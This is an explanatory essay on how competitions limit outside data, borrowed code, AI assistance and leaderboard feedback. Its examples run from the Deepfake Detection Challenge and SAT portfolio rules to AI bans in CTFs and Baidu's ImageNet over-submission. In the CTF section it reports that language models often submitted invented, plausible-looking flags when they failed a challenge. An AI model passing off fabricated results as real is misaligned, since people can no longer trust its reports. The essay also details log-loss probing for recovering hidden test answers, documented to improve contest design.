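In June 2026, AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest in which experts grade proofs for six problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its list of permitted models is stricter and includes only base models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families. Their developers publish the training data as well as the weights, so an organiser can search that data for the test problems. This is probably the closest an organiser can get to knowing what a pretrained model has seen, but the rule excludes most of the strongest models.

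### Data that every entrant can get

Many machine-learning contests allow outside data without capping the amount. Kaggle usually requires that the data be reasonably accessible to all entrants, to stop a team from winning because it owns a private collection.

Competitions differ on how public external data has to be. One DrivenData contest requires it to be free and public under a licence that permits commercial use. Another lets teams keep their data private as long as they have the right to use it and can share it with the organisers. The second rule allows the organisers to verify the result, but a company could win because it has a large private archive.

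Contests also differ on whether teams may train on data they make themselves. *DFGC 2022* (2022) reports on a contest in detecting swapped faces, where teams couldn't train on face swaps they had made unless they published and announced them during the contest. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), on decoding words from brain recordings, explicitly permits data that teams collect or generate.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

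The best-known dispute about a data rule arose in a contest to detect deepfakes, which are videos altered with AI, often to swap one person's face for another's. Facebook (now Meta) launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge on Kaggle in December 2019 with $1 million in prizes. According to Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), 2,114 participants entered. They received 115,000 training videos, which Facebook had made with paid actors who had agreed to take part. After the contest closed on 31 March 2020, Facebook ran the entries on 10,000 videos that no entrant had seen.

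*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) confirms that teams could also use external data if it complied with the contest's policies. Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* quotes two conditions: the data had to be available to all participants at no cost, and the team had to post access to it on the official forum before the entry deadline.

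A team called All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings. It had collected face images by hand from YouTube videos with a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse a work, even commercially, if they credit its creator. It had also used Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public dataset of faces. In June, Facebook announced that the top two teams had used external data that the rules did not allow, and first place went to Selim Seferbekov.

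According to the team, Facebook and Kaggle said it had satisfied the external-data rule but had broken separate rules on the documentation that winners must supply. They asked for additional permissions or licences from the individuals in the images. The team had none because the material came from public sources, and it could not identify the people. Facebook also felt that some of the data "clearly appears to infringe third party rights", but the team said it was unclear which data this meant.

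All Faces Are Real said it had not knowingly tried to undermine any rule, and asked why Kaggle had never explained that external data must also meet the stricter documentation rules. Other entrants had noticed the problem during the contest. Seferbekov had asked on the forum how the organisers would check that solutions complied. Another of Seferbekov's questions, about using YouTube videos, went unanswered for three months.

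Facebook's concern was legitimate. A CC-BY licence covers copyright but doesn't settle the privacy or publicity rights of the people in a video, and the person who uploads a video may not own it. Facebook also planned to help the winners release their code, so it had reason to avoid entries built on disputed material. But the external-data conditions that Synced quotes covered only fairness between entrants, which is a separate matter from the right to publish a model. The team learned that publication rights also mattered when it was too late to retrain.

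The organisers' standard was also hard to apply consistently. Meta AI reports that all the winners used pretrained EfficientNets, which they trained further only on the contest's videos. EfficientNets are image-recognition models trained on large numbers of photographs, many of them of people. Neither Meta AI nor Synced mentions anyone asking those people for permission.

Meta AI's final list still includes All Faces Are Real, in seventh place with a log loss of 0.445315, compared with 0.42798 for Seferbekov. Log loss penalises confident wrong answers, and lower is better. Meta AI doesn't explain the placing. Since the team had been ahead of Seferbekov before the ruling, the score probably belongs to a different entry, perhaps one without the disputed data. Critics on Kaggle and Twitter called the outcome a "semi-disqualification".

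The team had little recourse. Under the contest's rules, a participant in a dispute could recover only out-of-pocket expenses, up to ten dollars.

### What to settle before the contest opens

A later Meta contest, the Meta AI Video Similarity Challenge, made the requirement on rights explicit. Its rules, in DrivenData's *Phase 2 Submission*, require top teams to certify in writing that they have permission to use all their external data, and the sponsor may ask for documents. The rules also forbid one named source, the large media collection from which the organisers drew the contest's videos.

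The sponsor of this contest may disqualify a team that it believes lacks the necessary consents, whatever the team has certified, so entrants know about the risk but can't remove it. The sponsor may instead give a team a week to fix a problem, but it doesn't have to do so or even mention the problem. It would be fairer to let teams submit doubtful sources for approval while they still have time to train without them.

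Disputes and forum questions from these and other contests suggest that a usable data rule has to answer at least the following:

- What counts as data? The answer should cover pretrained models, teacher models and home-made examples, since a ban on "external data" leaves all of these open to argument.
- What is the cut-off date? A 2020 contest on predicting retweets allowed datasets published "before the beginning of the Competition". In the *COVID-19 Retweet Prediction Challenge Forum* (2020), one entrant asked whether this meant the first day covered by the training data, in September 2019. Another pointed out that a dataset published before July 2020 could contain tweets from the test set.
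- When must teams announce their data? A deadline that coincides with the entry deadline, as in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, lets a team post its data on the last day, when rivals can no longer use it.
- Which rights must a team hold, and how must it prove them? If the organisers need consent from people who appear in the data, they should ask for it at the start.
- Which text is authoritative? In *Clarification on use of external data* (2026), an entrant in a biodiversity contest noticed that the organisers' sample notebook suggested exploring other climate datasets, while the contest's information page allowed only the ones provided.

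The last of these takes almost no effort to get right. The entrant raised the contradiction five days after the contest opened, early enough for the organisers to correct it before anyone had much to lose.

### Testing on unseen domains

Automated planning competitions largely avoid having to police data by keeping the test secret. Entrants may prepare with whatever they like, but they can't tune their planners to the test domains because they don't know what those domains are. The International Planning Competition (2026) requires teams in its numeric tracks to submit source code, which the organisers run on domains and problems that stay secret until the evaluation. Evaluators of language models sometimes similarly use problems from mathematics contests held after a model's release.

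Past domains are public, so a planner may still benefit from its developers' experience with similar ones. This advantage is harder to call unfair, since the competition is meant to find methods that carry over to new domains.

Allowing bug fixes weakens the limit on prior knowledge of the problems. After the deadline, the organisers test each planner on the final problems. If it crashes, they send its team the logs and the problem files that seem to have caused the failure, so the team sees a small part of the test while it can still change its code. The organisers therefore check that each change only repairs the bug and doesn't add features or alter settings.

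Each entry in the learning tracks of the International Planning Competition (2023) has two parts, a learner and a planner. The organisers give the learner a domain and plan to supply 50 to 100 training tasks from it, in order of increasing difficulty. The learner can write any useful information to a file of domain knowledge, which the planner then uses to solve new tasks from the same domain. If the learner runs out of time, it receives a signal to save its file, and the organisers end the process 60 seconds later.

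In earlier editions, teams saw the domains and ran the learning themselves, so they could have adjusted their systems by hand for each one. In 2023, the organisers ran the learners on domains the teams had never seen, so every learner got the same data within the contest and no team could help its own. This is about as close as any of these competitions comes to capping data the way others cap time. The organisers can do this because planning domains are small and artificial enough for them to find new ones, and because the training fits on their machines.

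### Why SAT entrants supply problems

The SAT Competition needs hundreds of problems a year, and new ones from real applications are hard to find. Its participation requirements therefore state that each team in the main track must submit 20 instances (individual problems) that have not appeared in earlier competitions. Froleyks, Heule and Iser (2021) explain that collecting new instances from varied applications is also an important aim of the series, because researchers use the collections to develop and compare solvers.

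This creates a conflict of interest, since a team could submit problems that are easy for its own solver. The difficulty rule offers limited protection. At least 10 of the 20 instances must take MiniSat, an older solver, more than a minute, and the team's own solver must be able to solve them within an hour. These conditions exclude problems that are trivial or far too hard, but the second also guarantees that the team's solver can handle the instances, without guaranteeing that other solvers can.

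Dilution helps more, because every other team supplies instances too, but the risk isn't negligible. Suppose a contest has 400 problems and includes all 20 instances from one team, whose solver finishes them almost at once while a rival solves none. Each failure adds 10,000 seconds to the rival's total, so its PAR-2 score rises by 20 × 10,000 / 400 = 500 seconds. In the earlier invented example, solver A beat solver B by only 20 seconds. If the organisers picked five of the team's instances, the effect would still be 125 seconds.

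Publicity is another safeguard. According to its *Benchmarks* page, SAT Competition requires a description of the source and generation of each family of instances, which the organisers publish. People would notice a family that has no plausible application and that only its author's solver can handle, though possibly after the awards. The page lists the method for selecting instances as "TBA", so entrants can't tell from it how many of a team's problems could end up in the final set.

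The related Pseudo-Boolean Competition does limit each submitter's new instances to 5% of the final selection in a track, which would still allow 20 in a contest of 400 problems. It also draws the instances at random, and CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* (2026) includes the program and the random seed, so anyone can repeat the draw and confirm that the organisers didn't hand-pick the instances. The organisers had also planned to limit the number of easy instances, but they did not test that year's submissions for difficulty and selected from them purely at random.

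## Limiting borrowed code, human help and AI assistance

SAT Competition entrants must publish their solvers' source code. This lets anyone build on last year's winner, but also lets a team enter a program written almost entirely by other people. Borrowed code, human advice and AI assistance are harder to cap than computing time because they have no natural unit. Organisers therefore mostly sort entries by the kind of help they received.

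### How a portfolio wins without a new idea

SAT solvers differ in their methods and strengths. Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solvers assign values to variables until they reach a contradiction, then record a new rule that prevents the same mistake. Stochastic local search (SLS) solvers give every variable a value and keep changing values to satisfy more of the formula. They can find solutions quickly, but they can't prove that none exist.

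A portfolio that runs both kinds of solver can beat either one alone, even if they have to share the time. Suppose a contest has 200 problems of each of two types. Solver X solves 180 of the first type and 40 of the second, and solver Y does the reverse, so each solves 220. If each solver loses only 10 of its 180 successes when its time is halved, a portfolio of the two solves at least 340.

Olivier Roussel, an organiser of the 2011 SAT Competition, entered a portfolio called ppfolio. CRIL, Roussel's research centre, describes it as essentially a command that starts five existing solvers at once. Roussel chose the solver with the best results on the 2009 problems in each of three categories, and added a category's second solver if it solved at least ten problems that the first did not. The parallel version won 11 medals. A sequential version, which ran three solvers on one core with a third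 of the time each, won five.

Roussel had entered ppfolio only to show how well a naive portfolio could do, and wrote that the component solvers' authors deserved the medals. Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues point out in *The International SAT Solver Competitions* that a portfolio of past winners does not extend the set of problems that existing solvers can solve.

SATzilla, an older and more sophisticated portfolio, measures features of a formula and uses past results to predict which solver will do best on it. It won five medals, three of them gold, in each of 2007 and 2009. Xu, Hutter and colleagues kept it out of the main track in 2011 to avoid discouraging work on new solvers, as they explain in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (2012). Other portfolios competed that year, and two of them, ppfolio and 3S, together won 23 medals, seven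 of them gold, in 18 categories.

### From the 2011 medals to the 2026 rule

Järvisalo, Le Berre and Roussel (2011), in *Rules of the 2011 SAT Competition*, had placed no restriction on portfolios. The next year's event, the SAT Challenge, had a separate track for sequential portfolios, which drew only three entrants. Portfolios could also enter the main tracks, where the organisers gave separate awards for different types of solver in two of the three. SAT Challenge 2012's *Results* (2012) shows how many of 600 problems each type solved:

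| Main track | Best single-engine entrant | Best portfolio | ppfolio2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 475 | 531 | 423 |
| Hard combinatorial | 367 | 476 | 422 |
| Random | 423 | 321 | 253 |

SATzilla was the best portfolio in all three tracks. The simpler ppfolio2012 beat every single-engine solver on the hard combinatorial problems but did worse than the best of them on the other two sets. On random problems, CCASat, a new local search solver, beat SATzilla by 102 problems, probably because SATzilla didn't include it. A portfolio can only be as good as the solvers other people have written, which is a strong reason to keep rewarding those people.

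The rules then became stricter, and later slightly looser:

| Year | Treatment of portfolios |
|---|---|
| 2011 | No restriction |
| 2012 | Own sequential track, plus entry to the main tracks |
| 2013 | At most two solving engines in most tracks; anything allowed in one open track |
| 2019 and 2020 | Ban on combining solvers by different groups |
| 2021 | Ban on "pure" portfolios by different groups; combinations of different methods allowed |
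| 2026 | Much the same, but no limits on combinations in the cloud track |

SAT Competition 2013's *Description of the Tracks* (2013) did not count a preprocessor, a program that simplifies the formula before solving, as one of the two engines. It left the final decision on doubtful cases to the organisers and judges.

The organisers of the 2019 SAT Race, as the SAT Competition was called that year, gave two reasons for the ban. They did not want entrants to submit a tool that only chose between other people's solvers, since research on such tools was useful but not the competition's focus. They also wanted more new code, because most entrants were building on a single solver, MiniSat. The ban still stood in SAT Competition 2020 (2020).

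The SAT Competition's 2021 rules introduced most of the current wording. In 2026, the SAT Competition applies these conditions:

- A pure portfolio of solvers by different groups may not compete.
- Other combinations must use different methods, such as CDCL and local search, and not just different strategies within one method.
- Solvers that the entrants wrote entirely themselves are exempt.
- The limits on combinations do not apply in the cloud track.

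The rule does not define "pure", so it's unclear how closely two groups' solvers must work together to count as more than a portfolio. The exemption for self-written solvers also favours established groups, because a group that has written two CDCL solvers may combine them, but a newcomer may not combine two written by other people.

Both versions of the ban let a team modify one existing solver, so the ban does little about the second of the 2019 concerns. According to SAtRes, satsuma-iter+kissat won the 2026 main track, solving 276 problems. It combines satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in a formula, with Kissat, a solver by Armin Biere. University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026) reports that Biere received a special award that year because his open-source code had formed the basis of many winners. Entrants seem to have moved from one shared code base to another,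 although the newer one is much stronger.

### Do users want the best combination?

To measure how much users could gain from combining solvers, Xu and colleagues built SATzilla portfolios from the 2011 entrants. SATzilla solved 75.3% of the application problems, compared with 71.7% for the gold medallist. The gap was wider on crafted problems (66.0% to 54.3%) and random ones (80.8% to 68.0%). Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours SATzilla, which had data and solvers that weren't available to the competitors. But SATzilla also beat each of its component solvers in every category, so combining them helped.

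They proposed rewarding each solver for what it adds to a portfolio. Organisers would build a portfolio from all the entrants, then rebuild it without one of them and see how many fewer problems it solved. This would reward an unusual solver that does badly on average but solves problems no other solver can. An earlier scoring system had a similar effect. In 2007, a solver called TTS won silver with 39 solved problems while MiniSat took bronze with 72, because TTS had solved 12 that no other solver had.

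The annual competition for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which handle formulas that can include arithmetic and other structures, has a ranking of this kind. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, count the problems that at least one solver solved, with and without a given entrant. If the total is 500 with the entrant and 480 without it, its contribution is 1 − 480/500, or 4%, before adjustment for division size.

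This measure can penalize authors who publish good code. If another team enters a slightly modified copy of a solver, removing the original barely changes the total, because the copy solves nearly all the same problems. The original author could then lose almost all the credit.

The MiniZinc Challenge, for solvers of scheduling and other constraint problems, has a simpler rule that allows portfolios in its open class and automatically enters everything from the parallel class there (MiniZinc, 2026). The open class therefore shows whether a portfolio beats the ordinary solvers, while the other classes still reward people who write those solvers. This seems better than a total ban or a track only for portfolios, although it requires a workable definition of a portfolio.

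Portfolios won three of the four classical tracks at the 2018 International Planning Competition, and people complained that the results were hard to interpret and credit hard to assign. In *An Overview of the International Planning Competition*, Coles, Coles and colleagues raise the idea of a separate portfolio track but note that it would be hard to define. Their example is LAMA, a well-known planner that resembles a portfolio because it runs several searches in succession, although most people treat it as a single planner.

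The portfolios' advantage in 2018 also varied by track. In the cost-bounded track, where a plan's cost could not exceed a set limit, the best portfolio solved 87 problems and the best other planner solved 73. In the optimal track, the margin was only 126 to 124. Portfolios lost the agile track, which rewarded speed, perhaps because time spent on the wrong component lowers the score there.

### Hack tracks and derived solvers

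Some competitions encourage entrants to borrow code but limit how much of it they can change. In 2009 the SAT Competition introduced a hack track in which every entrant modified MiniSat. The organisers wanted to make entry easier for students and to find out which small changes improve a solver. According to the 2011 rules, most recent advances in CDCL solvers had needed fewer than ten lines of code each. When every entry starts from the same program, it is easier to attribute a better score to a particular change.

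The 2013 rules limited a hack to fewer than 1,000 changed characters, not counting spaces, and the organisers supplied a tool to count them. The SAT Competition still had this limit in 2024. By then the base was CaDiCaL, another of Biere's solvers, after a switch that Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) date to 2021. A character count is easy to check, but it doesn't measure effort. A team could use months of computing time to find a few better numerical settings and still change only twenty characters.

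SMT-COMP's rules distinguish three kinds of borrowing:

- A **portfolio solver** runs two or more SMT solvers on the same problem. Only the parallel track generally allows this.
- A **wrapper tool** calls other solvers for subtasks, such as simplifying a problem, but not for problems in the same logic as the original.
- A **derived tool** extends one solver by a different group, for instance with a new way of choosing strategies.

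Derived tools must put the base solver's name before their own. Since 2026, their teams must also submit source code, so the original authors can use any improvements. A derived tool can win a division only if its PAR-2 score is at least 10% better than its base solver's. Winterer and colleagues argue that the base solver deserves the credit if the improvement is marginal. The organisers still run and publish all derived entries.

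A derived tool must solve more extra problems to meet the 10% requirement if its base solver is weak. SMT-COMP's main track has a 20-minute limit, so PAR-2 counts each unsolved problem as 2,400 seconds. Suppose a base solver solves 900 of 1,000 problems in 40 seconds each, for a total of 276,000 seconds. A derived tool that takes 40 seconds for each extra problem would need to solve 12 more to improve that total by 10%. If the base solved only 500, the derived tool would need to solve 52 more. In both cases, it must solve roughly a tenth of the problems its base could not.

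The team that enters the derived tool also supplies the base solver for comparison. The rules don't require the latest version of the base solver, so an old one could make the improvement look larger than it is. Organisers could guard against this by also comparing the derived tool with any version of the base solver that its developers entered themselves.

### Limits on entries per author

A team that enters ten variants of a solver has ten chances to do well by luck, and the organisers have to run all ten. The SAT Competition therefore limits entries. In 2011, each submitter could enter three sequential and three parallel solvers per category. In 2013, each author could enter two solvers per track. In 2026, each person may co-author at most four solvers in the main track, two in the parallel track and one each in the hack and cloud tracks. Solvers that differ only in their command-line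 options count as separate entries.

Because the limit of four main-track solvers applies to people, not teams, a group of three could enter twelve by naming only one member on each. The limit also discourages sharing credit. Entrants who borrow code need not name its author as a co-author, but the rules encourage them to as a courtesy, unless this would take the author over the limit. Someone whose code is popular could use up all four places on other people's entries.

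Extra entries can cause more trouble when solvers score points by beating each other, as they do in the MiniZinc Challenge. Suppose solver X finds a better solution than solver Y on 48 of 100 problems and a worse one on the other 52. Y wins by 52 points to 48. Then X's team adds a copy that always finds slightly worse solutions than X but still beats Y on the same 48 problems. X gets 100 more points for beating its copy, and Y gets only 52 more. X now wins by 148 to 104, although neither X nor Y has changed. MiniZinc's organisers may reject variants that aren't interesting enough, such as copies of one solver with different parameters. SMT-COMP asks teams to justify multiple entries and strongly encourages them to enter at most two per category.

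### Separating automatic from human-assisted entries

Early planning competitions had to decide how to treat human knowledge about a domain. In the delivery problem, a general planner would have to work out that unloading a parcel in the wrong city is usually pointless, but a developer could write this down as a rule. Coles and colleagues list tracks for such hand-tailored planners in 1998, 2000 and 2002. With a separate track, general planners don't have to compete against hand-tailored ones, which would probably beat them. But the hand-tailored planners still aren't comparable with each other, because one team may have spent an afternoon on its rules and another several weeks.

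TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, separates automatic from manual runs. In an automatic run, nobody intervenes between the system receiving the search topic and producing its results. Any other run is manual, whether someone reworded one query or spent hours reading documents and searching again. This makes the boundary clear, but it groups very different amounts of human work in the manual category.

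CASP, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins, also sets different deadlines for automatic servers and human groups. Servers typically have three days to return a prediction, while human groups have about three weeks and can consult the servers' predictions. The human category therefore shows what experts can achieve with the automatic tools, not how people compare with machines. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as a human group in 2020, although the system did most of the work itself, so an entry's category may reveal little about how much help it received.

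### AI-written entries and AI in human contests

AI assistance complicates these categories because an AI system can write the entry, tune it or solve the problems directly. By 2025, AI agents had rewritten solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition into versions that beat the human-designed winners of 2025. The competition had no separate category for such solvers that year, but in 2026 it created sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with an award for the best in each track.

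Neither the tracks page nor the participation rules define "AI-generated" or "AI-tuned". A solver that an agent wrote from scratch is clearly AI-generated, but many programmers now use AI for part of their code. An entrant who wants a regular prize has a reason to call this ordinary programming. A disclosure form on which entrants stated which parts AI wrote, and whether it also chose the algorithm, would give the organisers more information than a label.

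Machine-learning contests have less reason to restrict AI assistance than contests that test people, since their aim is usually to find the best model. Kaggle's standard rules allow automated machine-learning tools if the entrant has a suitable licence. AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, restricts generative AI in its regular algorithm contests, but in 2025 it let an OpenAI system compete openly against human finalists in a special event. At the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, each team of three shares one computer without general internet access, so the organisers don't have to rely on trust alone.

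Online hacking contests have had much more trouble enforcing such limits. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden pieces of text, called flags. BYUCTF 2026 banned using AI to solve its challenges. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4.dev, 2026), a post by an organiser, reports that the organisers expected to ban five to seven of the top 25 teams but had to ban 65 before they had ten clean ones. The final scoreboard was days late.

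Some of these bans were for sharing flags or registering a second team to get around limits on the number of guesses, rather than for using AI. The organiser says the list was not published because AI use was often hard to prove and most bans resulted from the actions of a single team member. The 65 bans are good evidence that cheating was widespread near the top of the leaderboard, but they don't show how much of it involved AI.

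RITSEC CTF, another university contest, gives a clearer picture of AI use. sylvie.fyi's *ritsec 2026* (2026), by the event's challenge lead, says that the organisers disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams for breaking the AI rules. Teams could ask a chatbot to explain a general concept, but they could not give it the challenge files. The organisers used several methods to enforce this:

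- Some challenges would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but a language model almost no time. A very fast answer led to a closer look, but never to disqualification by itself.
- Teams had to submit flags as soon as they found them, so they couldn't explain a burst of answers by saying they had saved them up.
- The organisers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. People who had done the work were usually enthusiastic, while many others sent polished text that was obviously AI-written.
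- Language models that failed to solve a challenge often invented a plausible flag. Most disqualifications were for submitting one of these.

Only one of roughly twenty appeals succeeded, which suggests that the organisers made few mistakes, though a wrongly accused team might not have bothered to appeal. The checks focused on the top of the leaderboard, and sylvie.fyi is confident that a full search would have found many more violations. Thirty-six of the top 50 teams in the worldwide CTF standings took part, and the organisers disqualified all but eight of them.

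Two of the banned teams appeared to be run by staff of the AI companies Anthropic and Z.ai. An Anthropic representative acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards. A company can test its model without taking a place on a scoreboard meant for people, for instance by running the challenges offline.

KalmarCTF let teams declare that they had made little use of AI. These teams appeared on a separate "humans only" scoreboard with no prizes, so they had little reason to lie. This probably works only while the stakes are low. LakeCTF, run by a team at the Swiss university EPFL, banned AI entirely. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains that challenge authors were losing motivation because they feared AI would make their work pointless. According to EPFL, the contest's final is an eight-hour, in-person event for ten teams. Supervising 80 people in one place is much easier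 than investigating hundreds of teams online, but it limits how many can take part.

### The conditions behind AI olympiad results

Comparisons between AI systems and people are also difficult when the AI takes the test separately. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They work alone, without calculators or the internet. AI companies that report a medal-level score have used a variety of conditions:

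| System | Score out of 42 | Time | Help and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 28 | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | People translated the problems into formal language; leading mathematicians graded the answers |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | No tools or internet; three former medallists graded the proofs for the company |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 35 | Within the contest's time limit | Problems in ordinary language; the model had example solutions and general advice; IMO coordinators graded the proofs |

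The 2025 conditions were much closer to the students' than those of 2024. But equal time doesn't mean equal effort, because a company can run many lines of reasoning at once, and neither company said in its 2025 announcement how much computing its system had used. Both systems scored 35 by producing correct proofs for five of the six problems, but those scores aren't enough to determine which system was more efficient or how reliably either could repeat the result.

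The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar point in July 2025 by imagining changes to the olympiad for human teams. The students might get several days per problem, or use textbooks, software and the internet. The team leader might rewrite the problems more conveniently, let all six students work together and give them hints when they got stuck. The leader might also submit only the best solutions, and quietly withdraw if there were none. Tao argued that students who might not win bronze under the normal rules could reach gold under some of these. He advised against direct comparisons unless the test conditions were controlled and not chosen by the competitors, and declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand.

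Allowing more attempts can by itself greatly increase the chance of success. If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This helps only if the system or a person can identify the correct attempt. If the system does so itself, the selection is arguably part of its method, but if a person chooses, the result belongs with the human-assisted entries.

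## Limiting what entrants learn from the test set

Every score a competition returns reveals a little about the hidden test set, so organisers have reason to ration scores as well as computing time.

Extra test scores let a team keep its luckiest variant. According to ImageNet (2015), a team can also use them to decide which methods to develop further, a choice that entrants should make with the training data and a separate validation set.

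### Baidu's submissions to ImageNet

ImageNet told researchers on its server page that "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". In early 2015, several companies were competing for the lowest error rate in the classification task. Google's *Batch Normalization* (2015) reported an error of 4.82% and gave Microsoft's as 4.94%. *Deep Image* (2015), by Wu, Yan and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, reported 4.58% and described it as the best result to date.

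The organisers noticed irregular activity on 14 May and notified the Baidu authors on 17 May. On 19 May, ImageNet announced that an unnamed group had used multiple accounts to get around the limit. On 22 May, after consulting senior researchers, the organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. They explained that any new Baidu entry might build on the earlier results, and that the contest's tasks shared some of their data. The penalty was broader than Facebook's ruling in the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which affected a single contest.

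ImageNet published the details on 2 June. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, including more than 40 from 15 to 19 March. The limit allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

The notice included a message from the team, signed by Ren Wu, the paper's lead author. The team apologised for the "mistake" of exceeding the weekly limit and said it was reviewing its results and had added a note to the paper. Wu later defended the submissions, arguing in a statement quoted by AIwire (2015) that "you" in the rule meant an individual, so five co-authors could together have made around 260 submissions.

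The rule's wording was ambiguous, and saying "each team" would have prevented the argument. But Wu's reading, that the limit applied to each person, doesn't fit the record. At two submissions each, five people could have made ten in a week, not 40 in five days, and they would not have needed 30 accounts. dswalter adds in *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* that a limit per person would reward teams for recruiting more members.

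Baidu held its own inquiry and found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* reports that the company dismissed Wu. *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) called the dismissal ugly. It described Wu's explanation as plausible and suggested checking it against ImageNet's full record of submissions.

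### How much 200 scores are worth

The test set had 100,000 images, so each score was fairly precise. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* images, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At an error rate of 4.6%, it is √(0.046 × 0.954 / 100,000) = 0.00066, or 0.066 percentage points.

Suppose a team submits several equally good variants whose chance variations are independent. The more it submits, the more the best score exaggerates how good that variant is:

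| Variants submitted | Expected exaggeration in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 10 | 0.10 points |
| 48 | 0.15 points |
| 200 | 0.18 points |
| 1,000 | 0.21 points |

With 200 variants, luck would account for about three quarters of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. A team that stayed within the rules and used its full allowance of 48 submissions would have gained 0.15 points from luck, so breaking the limit added only about 0.03. Baidu's advantage from luck would be larger over a rival that submitted only once or twice. According to dswalter, the organisers' graphs show that Baidu's team submitted more often than all the other teams combined.

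Real variants gain less from luck because they make many of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their chance variations were 0.75, the advantage from 200 variants would fall by half, to 0.09 points. This kind of luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

Choosing changes by their test scores can gain much more, because small lucky gains add up. In a hypothetical case, a team tests two changes at a time and keeps the one that scores better. Neither change is a real improvement, but each alters the result on 200 images, with an even chance of making each one right or wrong. The better change gets about 8 more images right on average. After 100 rounds, which also take 200 submissions, the team has gained about 800 images, or 0.8 points, without improving its system. Real changes wouldn't be so independent, but even a fraction of this effect could exceed Baidu's lead.

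The organisers' graph of Baidu's scores over time shows clusters of similar results, one of which ended with the team's best score. dswalter interprets the clusters as periods when the team tuned its system on the test set. That seems likely, though the graph can't show what the team changed between submissions.

### Public and private leaderboards

ImageNet used the same images for feedback and for the official result, whereas Kaggle decides the result on its private leaderboard. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues), Kaggle shuffles the public and private examples together and releases them all without answers. Teams submit predictions for the whole set and shouldn't know which examples are private.

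A team that picks a variant with a lucky score on the public examples can't expect the same luck on the private ones. The public ranking may still be wrong for months, which can mislead entrants who use it to judge their progress. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also points out that an inflated public leaderboard can tempt inexperienced entrants to fit their own models to the public examples.

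The separation works only if the private examples are new. A 2017 Kaggle contest on cervical cancer screening failed to ensure this, and a researcher used it to show how much entrants can learn about the test set from their scores.

### How log-loss reveals the answers

In the first stage of that contest, entrants had to sort 512 test images into three categories. For each image, they submitted a probability for each category. The server returned the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, averaged over all 512 images.

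Whitehill (2017) explains in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* how an entrant can work backwards from this average. In an example with two images, the entrant chooses probabilities so that the penalty for the first image is 2, 1 or about 0.7, depending on its true category, and the penalty for the second is 8, 4 or about 0.02. If the server returns a log-loss of 3, the two penalties must add up to 6. The only pair that does is 2 and 4, so the entrant learns the true category of both images.

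With more images, the entrant can probe a few at a time and give the rest a probability of one third for every category. Each unprobed image adds the same known penalty whatever its category, so the entrant can subtract it. Whitehill mostly probed six images at a time, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations of answers, few enough for a computer to check them all.

Whitehill recovered all 512 answers in fewer than 100 submissions, without training a classifier or downloading the images. The contest allowed five submissions a day, so the attack needed only about 20 days and stayed within the limit. It produced a perfect log-loss of 0.00000 and placed fourth out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard, tied with several other entrants.

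In the second stage, the organisers added new images to the test set, but the public leaderboard still used the original 512, so Whitehill kept a perfect public score for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set. Whitehill dropped to 225th because the entry gave every category equal probability for the new images, which made up 75% of the set.

An entry with no classifier still placed 225th out of 848 because the final score included the 512 images whose answers had leaked. Whitehill recommends ranking entrants only on examples that never contributed to the scores they received.

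Hiding which examples count towards the public score makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. Whitehill simulated a contest with 2,048 test examples, of which the server scored a fixed but secret 512. The simulated attacker recovered 93.6% of the answers when the server reported scores to five decimal places, 59.4% with three places and 38.8% with one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Rounding therefore gives good protection only when it is too coarse to show honest entrants small improvements.

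### The Ladder

A simpler attack works when the server reports only the percentage of correct answers. For a test with yes-or-no answers, the attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50% and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each set kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation by Zheng with 1,000 test examples, this raised the public score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. The method would still get about half the answers right on new examples.

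Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose returning less information. Their algorithm has a margin, for instance 0.01, and handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the error rate of the new submission.
2. If this beats the team's previous best by more than the margin, it displays the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, it displays the previous best again.

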